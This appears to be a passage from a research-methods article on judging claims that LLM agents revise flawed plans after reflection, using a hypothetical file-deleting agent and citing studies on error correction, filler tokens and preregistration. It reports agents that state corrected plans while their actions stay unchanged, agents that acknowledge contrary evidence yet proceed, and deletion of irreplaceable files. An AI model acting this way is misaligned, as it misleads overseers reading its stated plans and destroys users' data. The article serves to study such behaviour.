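| Equal change | 15%, 45% | 13%, 43% | 14%, 38% |
| Change in words only | 15%, 45% | 13%, 17% | 14%, 15% |
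| No excess over filler | 43%, 45% | 15%, 17% | 36%, 38% |

If reflection changes 30% more of the flawed plans and 30% more of the sound ones, discrimination is zero. The request to reflect makes the agent change its plan, but whether a backup is missing doesn't affect how often it does so. The agent may be deferring to a hint of doubt, or it may prefer caution whenever someone raises the subject. The extra archives would still save some files, but always archiving would save more without any reflection.

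*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports a comparable finding about agents that rewrite their own code. It examines logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent's failure on one task prompts a change to its code. Of 145 changes, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4 if the changes were no better aimed at that failure than at the agent's others. Such changes can still be useful, for example if they remove a cause that many failures share, but they aren't evidence that the agent identified the particular fault.

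**Change in words only.** The agent's stated plans improve as much as before, but its actions hardly change. A developer who read only the restated plans would think the folder was much safer than it was. Dokme and colleagues saw a similar pattern in agents that had already made an error. On customer-service tasks, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of runs when given repair instructions, but didn't correct it in any of them. Across all models and tasks, a bare notice that something had gone wrong raised the number of corrected errors only from 28 to 33 out of 1,437 runs. Repair instructions raised it to 151, so a study that reports successful recovery also has to report what guidance its prompt included.

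*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed runs in which a fault had occurred. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the damage showed. The agents acted on that evidence in 7 of these runs, and in 19 they explicitly acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Even when agents replanned, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The folder agent could likewise choose a different delete command while still assuming that a backup exists.

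**Reflection does little better than filler.** Compared with a re-ask, reflection appears to change an extra 33% of flawed plans. Filler does almost as well, so reviewing the plan can't explain the benefit. The benefit may come from the extra computation, or from a pause that changes how the model responds. Kaplan found signs of such an effect in a small reasoning model trained partly on harmful advice. Without reasoning, the model gave the preferred answer to questions about self-interest 23 points less often than a comparison model. The difference was 15 points after 256 tokens of dots and 5 points after 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The effect of the dots is uncertain, but the effect of real reasoning was clearly larger. A similar result for the folder agent would suggest that some of the benefit came from reflection itself.

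Reflection can also be compared with a new attempt instead of filler, and small models often do better with the new attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a 6.1-point lower solve rate on coding problems when it reflected on a failed program than when it generated new ones. A model with 7 billion parameters did equally well with either method, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. These models are much weaker than current agents, so the results may not carry over.

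A null result can also mean that no reflection took place. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all its answers correct, so it never reflected.

### What to fix before seeing the data

A researcher who tries enough prompts, models and scoring rules will probably find a combination that makes reflection seem to work. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether models' estimates move toward an irrelevant number they just saw. The results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

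Vaccaro's remedy is to publish the plan before collecting data. For the folder test, that plan should include:

- the exact model version, temperature, token limits and reasoning setting
- the full text of every request and filler, and how many versions the investigator tried in pilots
- how the investigator made and selected the 200 transcripts
- the rules for a changed plan, a sound plan and an abandoned deletion, and for runs that fit none of them
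- the main outcome, the method for its interval and the weight given to broken plans

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds a plan for multiple comparisons. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level carry a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The folder test could use discrimination as its main outcome and the effect on action as its second, and treat everything else as exploratory.

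Some researchers object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds to repeat. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need it more, because nothing else discourages investigators from searching for a good result without disclosing the search. Investigators can still explore, as long as they label exploratory results and test them again on new transcripts.

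### Judging a published claim

Even a well-run test reveals little about what goes on inside the model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered questions about self-interest almost the same way as a model trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the preferred answer 30 percentage points less often. Measurements of its internal activity had also shifted, but training on good advice alone had moved one of them even further without making the model's behavior worse. Neither the answers nor the internal measurements alone showed what the training had done.

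A reader can put these questions to any claim that a model revises its intentions after reflection:

1. **Was there a plan to revise?** The model should have stated it before the request to reflect, in text that stayed in its context.
2. **What is the change compared with?** The control runs should start from the same transcripts and include both a re-ask and filler. A plain second attempt is also useful.
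3. **Did the test include sound plans?** Without them, a model that gives in to any doubt looks like one that finds its own mistakes.
4. **What did the prompt reveal?** Naming the flaw or the better plan turns the test into one of following advice.
5. **Is the new plan better?** Someone should have set the standard before seeing it, and the study should report broken plans as well as fixed ones. A planted flaw may also be easier to fix than a natural one. In He's experiments, revisions aimed at a failure helped when the instructions contained planted errors and did harm when they were clean.
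6. **How many independent scenarios are there?** A thousand runs from ten scenarios are still only ten scenarios.
7. **Did the action change?** The evidence should come from the command log and the surviving files. It applies to that task and those settings, since Shi and colleagues found that a single model could keep all of its announcements in one game and almost none in another.
8. **Did the reflection's content cause the change?** The excess over filler makes this more likely, but only altering or removing the stated reason tests it directly.
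9. **What did the researchers decide in advance?** They should report every prompt and model they tried, including those that showed nothing.
10. **Does the claim go beyond behavior?** The folder test can show that a request to reflect makes the agent keep more irreplaceable files. It can't show that the agent wanted to delete them, felt any doubt or cares whether they survive.
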